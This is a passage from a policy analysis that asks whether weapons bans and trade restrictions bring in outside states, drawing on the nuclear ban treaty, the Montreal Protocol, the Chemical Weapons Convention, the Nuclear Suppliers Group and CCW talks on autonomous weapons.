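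Meanwhile, the agreements that did restrict arsenals have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. According to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), the president of the UN General Assembly said there were no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972 and that the world total was likely to grow. In May, the NPT's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

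The parties to the ban held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Besides the 75 parties and 26 signatories, 46 states came as observers, compared with at least 33 at the first meeting of the parties in June 2022. The 2022 observers included four NATO members, Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium, as Jiji Press' *1st Meeting of Nuke Ban Treaty Opens without Japan* reported. No NATO member came in 2026, according to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕*. The treaty therefore lost the observers with the most influence over a nuclear-armed state, even though the total number of observers grew.

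The treaty's most promising route to influence was always through NATO allies, and the United States recognised this before negotiations began. It sent NATO members a memo dated 17 October 2016, shortly before the UN committee vote on whether to start talks. In the memo, published by ICAN (2016), it urged them to vote no, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations. Every ally voted no except the Netherlands, which abstained. CSIS notes that in the memo the United States expected "wide-ranging" effects on security relationships, although American officials said in public that the treaty would have none.

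Campaigners cite the memo as proof that a ban matters to weapon holders that do not join. The memo is good evidence that American officials feared losing bases, planning and cooperation if allies joined, but it does not show that this happened. The Mine Ban Treaty put pressure on the United States because its allies had joined and it had to work with them. In the memo, the United States used those same relationships to keep allies out of the nuclear ban, and this seems to have worked.

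Domestic pressure in the Netherlands was not enough to win the government's support for the treaty. The peace organisation PAX collected 40,000 signatures, which obliged parliament to hold a debate in April 2016. Chatham House describes a motion from that debate as an important reason why the Dutch government joined the negotiations. It was the only one of 29 NATO members to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

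*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* tests these forces across 197 states, 68 of which had ratified at the time of the study. States were more likely to ratify if others in their region had signed, but this effect was consistent only among states that already belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone and did not rely on nuclear weapons for their security. Of the 44 states that had nuclear weapons or an ally's protection, only Kazakhstan had ratified. Having an ICAN partner organisation made no detectable difference. This does not show that the campaign is ineffective, because well over 400 of its 650 partners were in the United States or countries allied with it, where governments are hardest to persuade.

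### Whether public opinion can move a government

The supporters' theory depends on voters, and two survey experiments tested how firmly voters support the ban. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan in August 2019. All of them read a short description of the treaty. A control group of 260 then said whether Japan should join, and 75 percent said yes. Each of the other four groups first read an argument against joining:

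- The treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella.
- It lacked an effective way to verify disarmament.
- It might damage the NPT.
- Most other respondents opposed it. (The researchers had made this up and told the respondents so afterwards.)

Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a shift of three or four points, but not a shift of twenty. The timing may have raised support, since the survey ran from 9 to 12 August, as Japan commemorated the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year found support of 65.9 percent.

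Americans were easier to persuade. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a parallel experiment with 1,219 people in the United States. The arguments about security and weak institutions each cut support for the treaty by nearly 20 points, but respondents' existing opposition to nuclear weapons hardly changed.

The US government can probably talk many voters out of supporting the ban. The Japanese government apparently cannot, but Japan's policy has not changed either. Before the treaty's 2026 review conference, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said that even attending as an observer "would send the wrong message", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference*. Baron and his colleagues had expected that Japanese leaders would be unable to avoid the treaty. They have avoided it so far,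 probably because few people choose a party on this issue. We would learn more from a survey that asked voters what they would give up for the treaty, such as a tax cut or a preferred candidate, than from another measure of approval.

### Whether the treaty helped the victims of nuclear tests

At the close of the conference, ICAN's Melissa Parke claimed that it had affected two nuclear-armed states. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before the conference, and France had expanded its compensation law during it. Parke said both governments knew this was a key issue for the meeting.

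A campaign for nuclear test veterans that began in 1984 is a more convincing explanation for Britain's decision to hold an inquiry into its Cold War tests. WPXI's *UK nuclear test veterans win 40-year battle for inquiry into Cold War tests* traces the decision to that campaign. In September 2026, a former defence minister admitted that he had "inadvertently misled" Parliament about blood tests on the veterans. 10 Downing Street's *Nuclear test veterans and their families have waited too long for the truth* also credits the campaigners, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham called theirs "a campaign close to my heart". The government aims for an interim report by October 2027, the 75th anniversary of Britain's first test.

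The French bill predated the conference. It came out of a parliamentary inquiry, and Tahiti Infos' *Une proposition pour retoucher la loi Morin* (2025) reports that parliament registered it on 2 December 2025, a year earlier. The National Assembly passed a first version in January 2026, and the Senate approved an amended one in May by 342 votes to none, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le Sénat adopte à l'unanimité la proposition de loi Reid Arbelot* (2026). The final vote on 1 December was 203 to none, with 99 abstentions.

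The French government's behaviour also counts against Parke's claim. Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* reports that the government supported the bill at first but tried to narrow it a week before the final vote, citing a cost of 2.3 billion euros. A government worried about its image in New York would have had good reason to wait. Tahiti Infos' *Essais nucléaires* (2026) attributes the bill's passage partly to the approaching presidential election.

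The treaty may over the years have made survivors' cause harder to ignore, because it obliges its parties to help victims in their own territory and its meetings give survivors an audience. But a government can help veterans without questioning its arsenal, and Britain and France have honoured both their nuclear weapons and the people harmed by testing them. *More British veterans to receive medal commemorating their nuclear service* (2024) quotes a British minister praising test veterans for laying "the foundation for the decades of security" that followed. The French armed forces minister likewise wanted her country to recognise Polynesia's decisive contribution to its deterrent.

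The conference's own decisions may do more for the victims. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme that matches affected communities with offers of help, but postponed an international trust fund.

### Whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol is a precedent

Supporters of the nuclear ban often cite the ban on poison gas as a precedent, but the dates on which the main powers joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 contradict the CSIS analysis's account of it. The analysis describes the protocol as a ban that "did not include any weapons possessors" but still prepared the way for treaties that eliminated chemical and biological weapons. If that account were true, the protocol would be the best precedent available for the nuclear ban.

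| State | Became a party | Large-scale use of gas in war, 1930–1945 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1926 | None |
| Italy | 1928 | Ethiopia, 1935–1936 |
| Soviet Union | 1928 | None |
| Germany | 1929 | None |
| Britain | 1930 | None |
| Japan | 1970 | China, from 1937 |
| United States | 1975 | None |

By the end of 1930, the Protocol bound most of the major powers that had used gas in the First World War or kept stocks of it afterwards. Germany is a partial exception, because the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to have chemical weapons, though it had the industry and experience to make them. Among the main powers, only Japan and the United States were not bound by the Protocol.

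States with chemical weapons could join the 1925 Geneva Protocol because it let them keep their stocks, and France, Britain and the Soviet Union also reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A nuclear treaty on the same model would ban only the first use of nuclear weapons, so nuclear-armed states could sign it without dismantling any.

The record of gas warfare in the 1930s and 1940s also suggests that the threat of retaliation restrained states more than membership in the Geneva Protocol did. Italy, a party, used gas against Ethiopia, which had none. Japan, which was not a party, used it against China, which could not respond in kind. Germany and Britain were both parties and could retaliate against each other, and neither used gas on the battlefield on a large scale.

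The supporters' best evidence is the United States, which had large stocks of chemical weapons and was not a party to the Geneva Protocol. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the country would not use gas first because civilised opinion had outlawed it. This meets the tests of both conduct and justification, though fear of German retaliation against American allies would have been reason enough. But this too was restraint only in use, since the United States kept its stocks for decades afterwards.

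The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 required its members to eliminate their chemical weapons, 68 years after the Geneva Protocol. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. Neither had much use for chemical weapons because it also had nuclear weapons. States giving up nuclear weapons would not have that fallback.

### Whether the treaty needs more time

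Critics have argued since 2017 that the ban would not reduce arsenals, and NATO said so on the day the treaty opened for signature. *Responding to the "Ban"*, an official defence of American policy from President Trump's first term published by New Paradigms Forum, argues that the NPT obliges the United States to negotiate on effective disarmament measures and creates no duty to pursue ineffective ones. Others fear that the ban polarises states and makes nuclear-armed states less willing to give up their weapons. This claim is hard to support, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's rivalry with the United States are enough to explain the recent build-up.

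A more serious criticism is that the pressure falls unevenly on nuclear-armed states. Sauer and Reveraert themselves expect a livelier debate in democracies than in autocracies, and name Britain as the nuclear-armed state most likely to come under pressure in the medium term. If the theory worked as they describe, Britain might disarm while Russia, China and North Korea did not. Britain has roughly 225 warheads, less than 2 percent of the world total. Supporters reply that one state's example could influence others, but Russia would have little reason to follow a rival that had made itself weaker.

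Events in Britain have so far gone against the forecast. Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader in 2018 and a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons, lost the 2019 election. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling on Britain's stockpile to 260 warheads, instead of cutting it to 180 as previously planned. In 2025 it announced that it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs.

Supporters answer that it is too early to judge. The treaty was adopted nine years ago and has been in force for less than six. *Why do states commit* notes that pressure from civil society may need years or decades to produce legal commitments, and those on chemical weapons took most of a century. This is a good reply to anyone who expected nuclear-armed states to have disarmed by now.

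The argument that the treaty needs more time is less convincing about the earlier steps in its supporters' own theory. Well before any nuclear-armed state disarms, allies should be moving closer to the treaty, and nuclear-armed states should sound more defensive about their arsenals. Instead, the NATO members that had observed the treaty's meetings have stopped attending, and Britain has planned for more warheads. No NATO member has joined the nuclear ban, whereas 24 of NATO's 26 members had joined the Mine Ban Treaty nine years after its adoption. Mines are much easier to give up, but that suggests the obstacle is the value of nuclear weapons to the states that rely on them, which more time will not change.

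The war in Ukraine complicates the comparison because it made deterrence more attractive to European governments just as the treaty was getting started. In a calmer decade, some allies might return as observers, and one of the five countries thought to host American nuclear bombs (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) might ask for their removal. But the United States removed its bombs from Greece in 2001 and Britain by 2008 without any ban treaty, so a removal would be evidence that the treaty worked only if the host government asked for it and cited the ban as a reason.

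## When trade restrictions bring outsiders in

Unlike stigma, trade restrictions can work on a government that does not care what others think, because they cost it money. Parties to a treaty can refuse to sell outsiders the restricted good or the inputs for it. They can also refuse to buy products that contain the good or were made using it.

The weapons bans described so far make little use of trade restrictions to bring outsiders in. Their bans on transfers put no pressure on an army that makes its own mines. Some environmental treaties use trade restrictions much more. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a proposed plastics treaty, describes such rules as a way to give outsiders a reason to join and to stop those that stay out from profiting from everyone else's efforts.

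The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. These chemicals do the same damage wherever they escape, so a large country that stayed out could have undone much of the parties' work. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

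### What Article 4 barred, and when

Article 4 of the protocol covers trade with outsiders. The table gives its rules for the main CFCs and for halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The dates come from the treaty text and from the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the fullest account of how the rules worked in their first decade.

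| Trade with outsiders | Rule for parties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals | Banned | From January 1990 |
| Selling the chemicals | Banned | From January 1993 |
| Buying listed products that contain them | Banned, unless the party had objected to the list | Within a year of May 1992 |
| Buying products made with them but not containing them | Parties to decide whether a ban was feasible | Rejected in 1993 |
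| Selling technology to make or use them | Discouraged, with no new subsidies | From 1989 |

In the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol, UNEP's *Article 4*, the export ban applied only to developing-country parties, which had to stop selling to outsiders in 1993. Rich countries, which made most of the chemicals, could still export to outsiders. But the protocol limits each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. Every tonne an American company sold to an outsider therefore reduced the amount American users could have. This gave exporters a reason to press their customers' governments to join. Amendments later banned the exports for all parties.

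The list of products containing the chemicals had six categories, including refrigerators, air conditioners for cars and trucks, and most aerosols. Customs officers could enforce it fairly easily because a refrigerator's cooling system either contains CFCs or does not.

Products made with CFCs, which in the late 1980s ranged from electronics to frozen food, were much harder to ban. The parties' technical panel found that a laboratory could sometimes detect traces of the chemicals, at great expense, but that CFC solvents used to clean electronics left no detectable trace. In UNEP's *Decision V/17* of 1993, the parties concluded that a ban was not feasible "at this stage" and asked the panel to keep reviewing it.

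### An exemption for outsiders that comply

Under paragraph 8 of Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, a meeting of the parties may exempt a state that has not joined from the trade restrictions if the state fully complies with the protocol's controls and submits data to prove it. The 1987 exemption covered only parties' imports from such a state, while the amended version in UNEP's current *Article 4* also covers their exports to it. According to a government briefing from the Global Atmosphere Division, states outside the protocol had until 31 March 1993 to declare their compliance and submit the data.

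UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists Colombia as an early case. Later cases include Belgium, Poland and Portugal, which were parties to the protocol but had not ratified one of its amendments. A state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical, so the parties could apply the same trade pressure each time they added a chemical.

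The exemption also made the restrictions easier to defend under trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) normally forbids import and export bans and requires members to treat each other's goods alike. It makes exceptions for measures that protect health or conserve exhaustible resources, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. The OECD points out that paragraph 8 ties the restrictions to what an outsider does rather than whether it has joined. No government had brought a trade dispute over the protocol by 1997, so the argument had not been tested.

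### Why South Korea, China and India joined

South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best evidence that Article 4 brought in a state that might otherwise have stayed out. Korea made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient, so refusing to sell it CFCs would soon have done little harm. But Korea also exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and Article 4 threatened its access to American and European buyers.

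A year later, the parties gave up on banning products made with CFCs. Customs officers could not have enforced that ban, which was the part of Article 4 that most endangered Korean electronics. The threat may have worked because nobody had yet established that it was unenforceable. A government facing a similar threat today would probably ask its engineers whether foreign inspectors could detect anything before it decided to join.

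China and India had large home markets and less to fear from losing exports. Both said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. At a meeting in London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with another $80 million for when China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting, but membership grew quickly after it.

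Trade still mattered to China, whose refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD reports that these shifts helped persuade China to move its phase-out forward five years, to 2005. It also notes that consumers in the main markets had begun to prefer CFC-free products, so Article 4 was probably only part of the reason.

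The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that joined ten extra years before they had to cut their use of CFCs and halons. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of these chemicals nearly doubled in China and nearly tripled in India, while it fell by 88 percent in the European Union. Trade pressure and money led China and India to join well before the rules changed how much they used.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, looks for the effect in ratification dates. He models joining as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and estimates whether one government's decision speeds up or delays the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report his finding that early members caused others to follow because of the trade restriction. This is better evidence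 than a list of accessions, but it depends on how well the model separates trade pressure from other changes in the same years, such as the arrival of the fund. Brack (1996), in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, also concludes that the trade rules helped significantly to attract members. The OECD, which draws heavily on Brack, agrees that they mattered but thinks nobody can measure each cause's share.

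### Other reasons for the ozone treaty's success

CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80 percent within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021). Most of that fall took place in countries that had helped negotiate the protocol and did not need Article 4 as a reason to join.

Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper than almost anyone had expected. American industries had argued that no acceptable alternatives existed, but in October 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could have alternatives on the market in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Some users saved money. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year.

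The leading producers also stood to gain from the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that the companies making ozone-depleting chemicals were the best placed to develop and sell substitutes, and that the treaty created a market for these substitutes while closing the market for the original chemicals. He adds that ozone depletion harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and that the cost of preventing it was modest by comparison.

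The trade rules gave states with export industries a reason to join early, and they stopped factories from moving to a state outside the treaty and selling back to the parties. Substitutes and funding alone could not have done either. The OECD knew of very few factories that had moved to escape the controls. This may be the episode's most useful result for anyone who worries that a ban will drive firms abroad, although widespread membership also left firms with few places to move.

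Weapons bans have fewer of these advantages. A country could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, but nuclear weapons have no obvious substitute as a deterrent. The ozone treaty also included the largest users of CFCs from the beginning. American industries used about a third of the CFCs produced worldwide in 1987, and the United States had been asking for international controls for years. Article 4 therefore shows how a treaty that includes the main holders can bring in the rest, but not that a coalition without them could do the same.

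### Barrett's participation threshold

In 1997, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, published a model of trade sanctions that explains why the pressure to join a treaty grows with its membership. Every country benefits from a healthy ozone layer, so each would rather let others pay to protect it. But if parties stop trading with outsiders, the outsiders lose another trading partner each time a country joins. Once the number of parties passes the participation threshold, which Barrett calls a tipping point, an outsider does better by joining than by staying out.

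The following numbers are invented. An outsider has 100 equal trading partners. Complying with the treaty would cost it 20, and each partner that joins costs it 0.5 in lost trade. If m partners have joined, staying out costs 0.5 × m, so joining pays when

0.5 × m > 20, or m > 40.

The outsider stays out when the treaty has 30 parties, because it loses only 15 by doing so, but joins when there are 60 parties and it would lose 30. If other outsiders are in the same position, its joining increases the amount they lose by staying out.

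The same arithmetic allows two lasting outcomes. If nobody joins, no country gains by joining alone. If everybody joins, a country that left would lose 50 in trade to save 20. Nobody leaves, so the parties never have to cut off trade. A treaty with 35 members may therefore shrink, while one with 45 may grow until it includes everyone.

A treaty can get its members past the threshold by taking effect only after enough states ratify it, which in this example means more than 40. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Counting consumption made sense because real trading partners differ in importance, and losing the American market would have hurt Korea far more than losing Iceland's. But it also meant that the treaty could hardly have taken effect without the United States.

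The threshold of 40 assumes that joining costs the newcomer no trade. In fact it must also apply the restrictions to the outsiders that remain. If that costs it 0.5 for each of them, joining pays only when

0.5 × m > 20 + 0.5 × (100 − m), or m > 70.

| Partners that have joined | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining, if trade with outsiders continues | Cost of joining, if it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
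| 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

An outsider's threshold will be closer to the lower one if it sells mainly to parties to the treaty, and may be above 70 if it sells mainly to other outsiders. A group of outsiders that trade mostly with each other can resist joining for a long time.

The example also shows why the ozone treaty needed its fund. Suppose a country with a large home market loses only 0.1 by staying out for each partner that joins. Even if all 100 join, it loses 10, which is less than the 20 it would pay to comply, so it never joins. If a fund pays 12 of the 20, joining costs the country only 8, and it is better off joining once more than 80 partners have joined, leaving aside its trade with the remaining outsiders. China and India were probably in a similar position in 1990.

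Barrett and Dannenberg analyse a more general version, in which members put tariffs on goods from outsiders. If outsiders do not retaliate, the result depends on how much trade is worth compared with what a country saves by leaving the effort to others. Everyone may join, or only some countries, or nobody, or there may be a threshold as in the example. If outsiders can retaliate, either nobody joins or there is a threshold, which countries may fail to reach. They criticise William Nordhaus's influential proposal for a "climate club" because it assumes that countries promise beforehand not to retaliate, which they do not think would be credible.

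In a laboratory experiment, groups of players voted on whether to link trade to a shared goal. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone, while in the other, the link took effect only if a large enough majority voted for it. Players tried the link more often when one vote was enough, but they then failed more often to get everyone to cooperate. Groups did better overall when they needed the majority. Laboratory players have much less at stake than governments, but the result supports setting a minimum membership before any restriction begins.

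All the countries in Barrett and Dannenberg's model are alike. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, instead consider two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much environmental damage they suffer. In their simulations, the threat of an embargo sometimes holds together an agreement that would otherwise fall apart. In other cases it is unnecessary, useless or even harmful.

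### When members prefer to restrict trade

An outsider has no reason to join if it expects the parties to keep trading with it. Restricting trade also hurts the parties, so they will do it only if tolerating the outsider would hurt them more. Suppose each member would lose 0.3 by cutting off trade with an outsider. If tolerating the outsider would let factories move there and sell back to the members, and each member would lose 0.4 as a result, the members will restrict trade. If each would lose only 0.1, they will keep trading, and the outsider can predict this.

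Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible because keeping out goods from outsiders protected the parties' own manufacturers and prevented pollution from moving abroad. He warns that penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe. A mild restriction may be believable but too weak to change an outsider's mind, while a general embargo would be strong enough but would hurt the members so much that nobody would expect them to impose it.

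Barrett also writes that the parties never imposed the protocol's trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. This is hard to reconcile with the protocol itself, which banned imports of CFCs from non-parties starting in January 1990, before Korea, China and India had joined. He may mean that the parties never had to cut off much trade. That would fit his model, in which a successful threat leaves no one outside to punish.

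The Kyoto Protocol on climate change allowed its parties to bar a country that broke the rules from trading emission permits. But suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits for every country that needed to buy them, giving those countries good reason to object. The World Trade Organization's penalty works better because the country injured by a violation imposes it. When the United States kept its illegal steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods that included Florida citrus, a year before a presidential election in which Florida might again be decisive. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

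The Basel Convention bans its parties from trading hazardous waste with outsiders but lets them make separate agreements to do so. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, and it has traded waste with parties under such agreements. The exception may be sensible for waste management because it requires safe handling, but it also gives the United States less to gain by ratifying.

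### How the Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade with outsiders

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same method to chemical weapons. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with looser rules for those more useful to ordinary industry.

| Schedule | Example | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | Banned since the convention took effect in April 1997 |
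| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and for making mustard gas | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that is now a raw material for plastics | Parties may sell if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The ban on trading Schedule 1 chemicals with outsiders does little to persuade them to join, because hardly anyone trades in these chemicals. The ban on Schedule 2 chemicals does cost outsiders business. Industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in the largest amounts, so a ban on them would hurt outsiders most, but it would also hurt the parties' own exporters. The convention required the parties to consider stricter rules for Schedule 3 after five years, and they have not banned the trade.

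The Schedule 2 rules helped supporters of the convention in the United States. The American chemical industry's main association lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty and warned that staying out could cost companies as much as $600 million a year in sales. The Senate voted in favour on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention took effect. The association had an obvious interest in giving a high figure. Its warning was also relevant only to whether the United States would join, since the country had decided years earlier to destroy most of its chemical weapons.

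The restrictions have had less effect on states that wanted to keep the option of chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out, and Egypt has long tied its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons. Syria also stayed out for 13 years after the ban on Schedule 2 trade began, and it built up stocks of sarin and mustard gas. It joined in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes. These governments judged that complying would hurt them far more than losing imports of Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol.

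### Nuclear suppliers and the exemption for India

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on common export rules, which are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own licensing laws. In 1992 the group decided that a state without recognised nuclear-weapon status could buy reactors and fuel only if it accepted international inspection of all its nuclear activities.

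India could not meet that condition and keep its weapons. It first tested after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so it could join the treaty only by giving up its whole arsenal. In the example, if compliance costs an outsider 80 and it can lose at most 50 in trade, it will stay out however many members the treaty has.

Export controls still slowed India's nuclear power programme, even though India copied the Canadian reactor design and used its own uranium. Planners had aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but the country had only about 4,100 in 2008, when a uranium shortage kept its reactors running at roughly half capacity. Poor management and a lack of money also contributed to the shortfall. The controls did not stop the weapons programme, and India tested again in 1998.

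The suppliers conceded before India did. In 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civil nuclear trade, and on 6 September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed by consensus to exempt India from the inspection rule. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, and France and Russia hoped to sell it reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to drop their objections, after heavy American pressure.

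In return, India agreed to separate its civil and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspection, and repeat its promise not to test. Supporters could say that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Critics replied that imported fuel for civil reactors would leave more of India's own uranium for weapons. Both were right, but the exemption cannot count as a success for denying trade, because India gained the trade while keeping its arsenal and staying outside the treaty.

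The exemption required India to do only part of what parties must do, while paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol requires an outsider to do everything its parties must do. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, but China went on to supply Pakistan with two more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. An exemption for one valued outsider makes it harder for members to refuse later requests from other outsiders or from each other.

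### When denying trade works

Trade restrictions are most likely to bring in an outsider, or at least to slow it down, when four conditions hold: the members control something the outsider needs, they can detect evasion, the outsider cannot soon replace the supply, and the members accept their own losses.

The parties' leverage usually comes from controlling an input, such as reactor fuel or advanced computer chips, but it can also come from controlling a market. Korea could make its own CFCs but could not replace American and European buyers of electronics. In either case the parties need most of the world's supply or demand, because an outsider needs only one willing partner that is large enough. Trade restrictions are the weakest part of a ban that the main holders of the restricted capability have not joined, since those holders are often the main suppliers as well.

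Evasion is easiest to detect when restricted goods leave traces or come in large, recognisable units. CFCs leave traces in the air, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite a 2019 study by Rigby and colleagues that linked an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC to China. Such measurements show that somebody is cheating but do not stop shipments at the border. In the 1990s smugglers moved an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, often by labelling new CFCs as recycled ones, which parties could still trade legally. Nuclear suppliers had a similar problem with dual-use parts. In the 1970s Pakistan bought components for its uranium centrifuges piece by piece from European firms, and many were not on any control list.

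How long an outsider needs to replace a restricted supply matters as much as whether it can. Restrictions tend to weaken over time because they give the target a reason to build its own industry. If the parties had waited a few more years, Korea might have been self-sufficient in CFCs, though it would still have needed customers. India replaced foreign reactors over three decades at great cost, but it could not make up for the uranium deposits it lacked. Denial can therefore delay an outsider even when it does not bring it into the treaty, and the value of that delay depends on how the parties use it.

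Members lose more the longer a trade restriction lasts. The country with the most to sell loses the most, so it has the strongest motive to ask for an exception. The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept its restrictions on India for 16 years after 1992, until its most powerful member decided it would rather have India's cooperation. A coalition can reduce the risk of such exceptions by compensating the members that lose most, as the ozone fund did for poorer countries, or by choosing a restriction that also protects its members' industries.

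## Whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons with the military powers or without them

Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons can negotiate them in a forum where every military power has a veto, or write a treaty among themselves and hope the powers respond to it. The sponsors of the landmine and cluster munitions bans first tried the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, and left when it produced too little. The sponsors of rules on autonomous weapons are still working in the CCW, where they began in 2014.

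The CCW is a framework convention with separate protocols on particular weapons. A protocol takes effect once 20 states accept it, and it binds only the states that do. The United States and Russia could therefore let the others adopt a strict protocol and decline to join. Both have opposed a binding text anyway, which suggests that they expect it to put them at some disadvantage even if they stay outside. India hinted at the same worry in September 2026, when its ambassador said that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

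### Twelve years of talks

CCW members held their first expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, but the CCW's 2021 review conference took no step towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage.

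In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that wanted voluntary guidelines. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

Under the agreed elements, international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and complying with it requires human judgement and control. The elements also include measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life cycle and to keep people accountable for its use.

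The group had struggled for years to describe what the rules would cover. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers to a combination of weapons and other technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained at its United Nations session in September that the final version depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A surveillance drone that can also find and strike a tank by itself would count. The description seems to leave out a weapon that attacks only a particular group of targets its users have picked, such as one column of tanks, but it covers the same weapon if they send it to attack any tank it finds.

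Some governments weakened the text in the last week. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Dropping design and development may matter most, because rules that cover only use would leave armies free to build and store the weapons, as the Geneva Protocol did with poison gas.

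Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations, that its acceptance did not acknowledge them as customary law, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey can point to this statement if other states later claim that the elements have become customary law.

### What the members agreed in November 2026

When the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, taking part in the debate. No other state supported Russia's demand, according to a report by the German news agency DPA cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates did much of the week's work behind closed doors and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

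The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. A News reports these terms, and the "by consensus" wording comes from Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

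| Proposal | Task | Legal form | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
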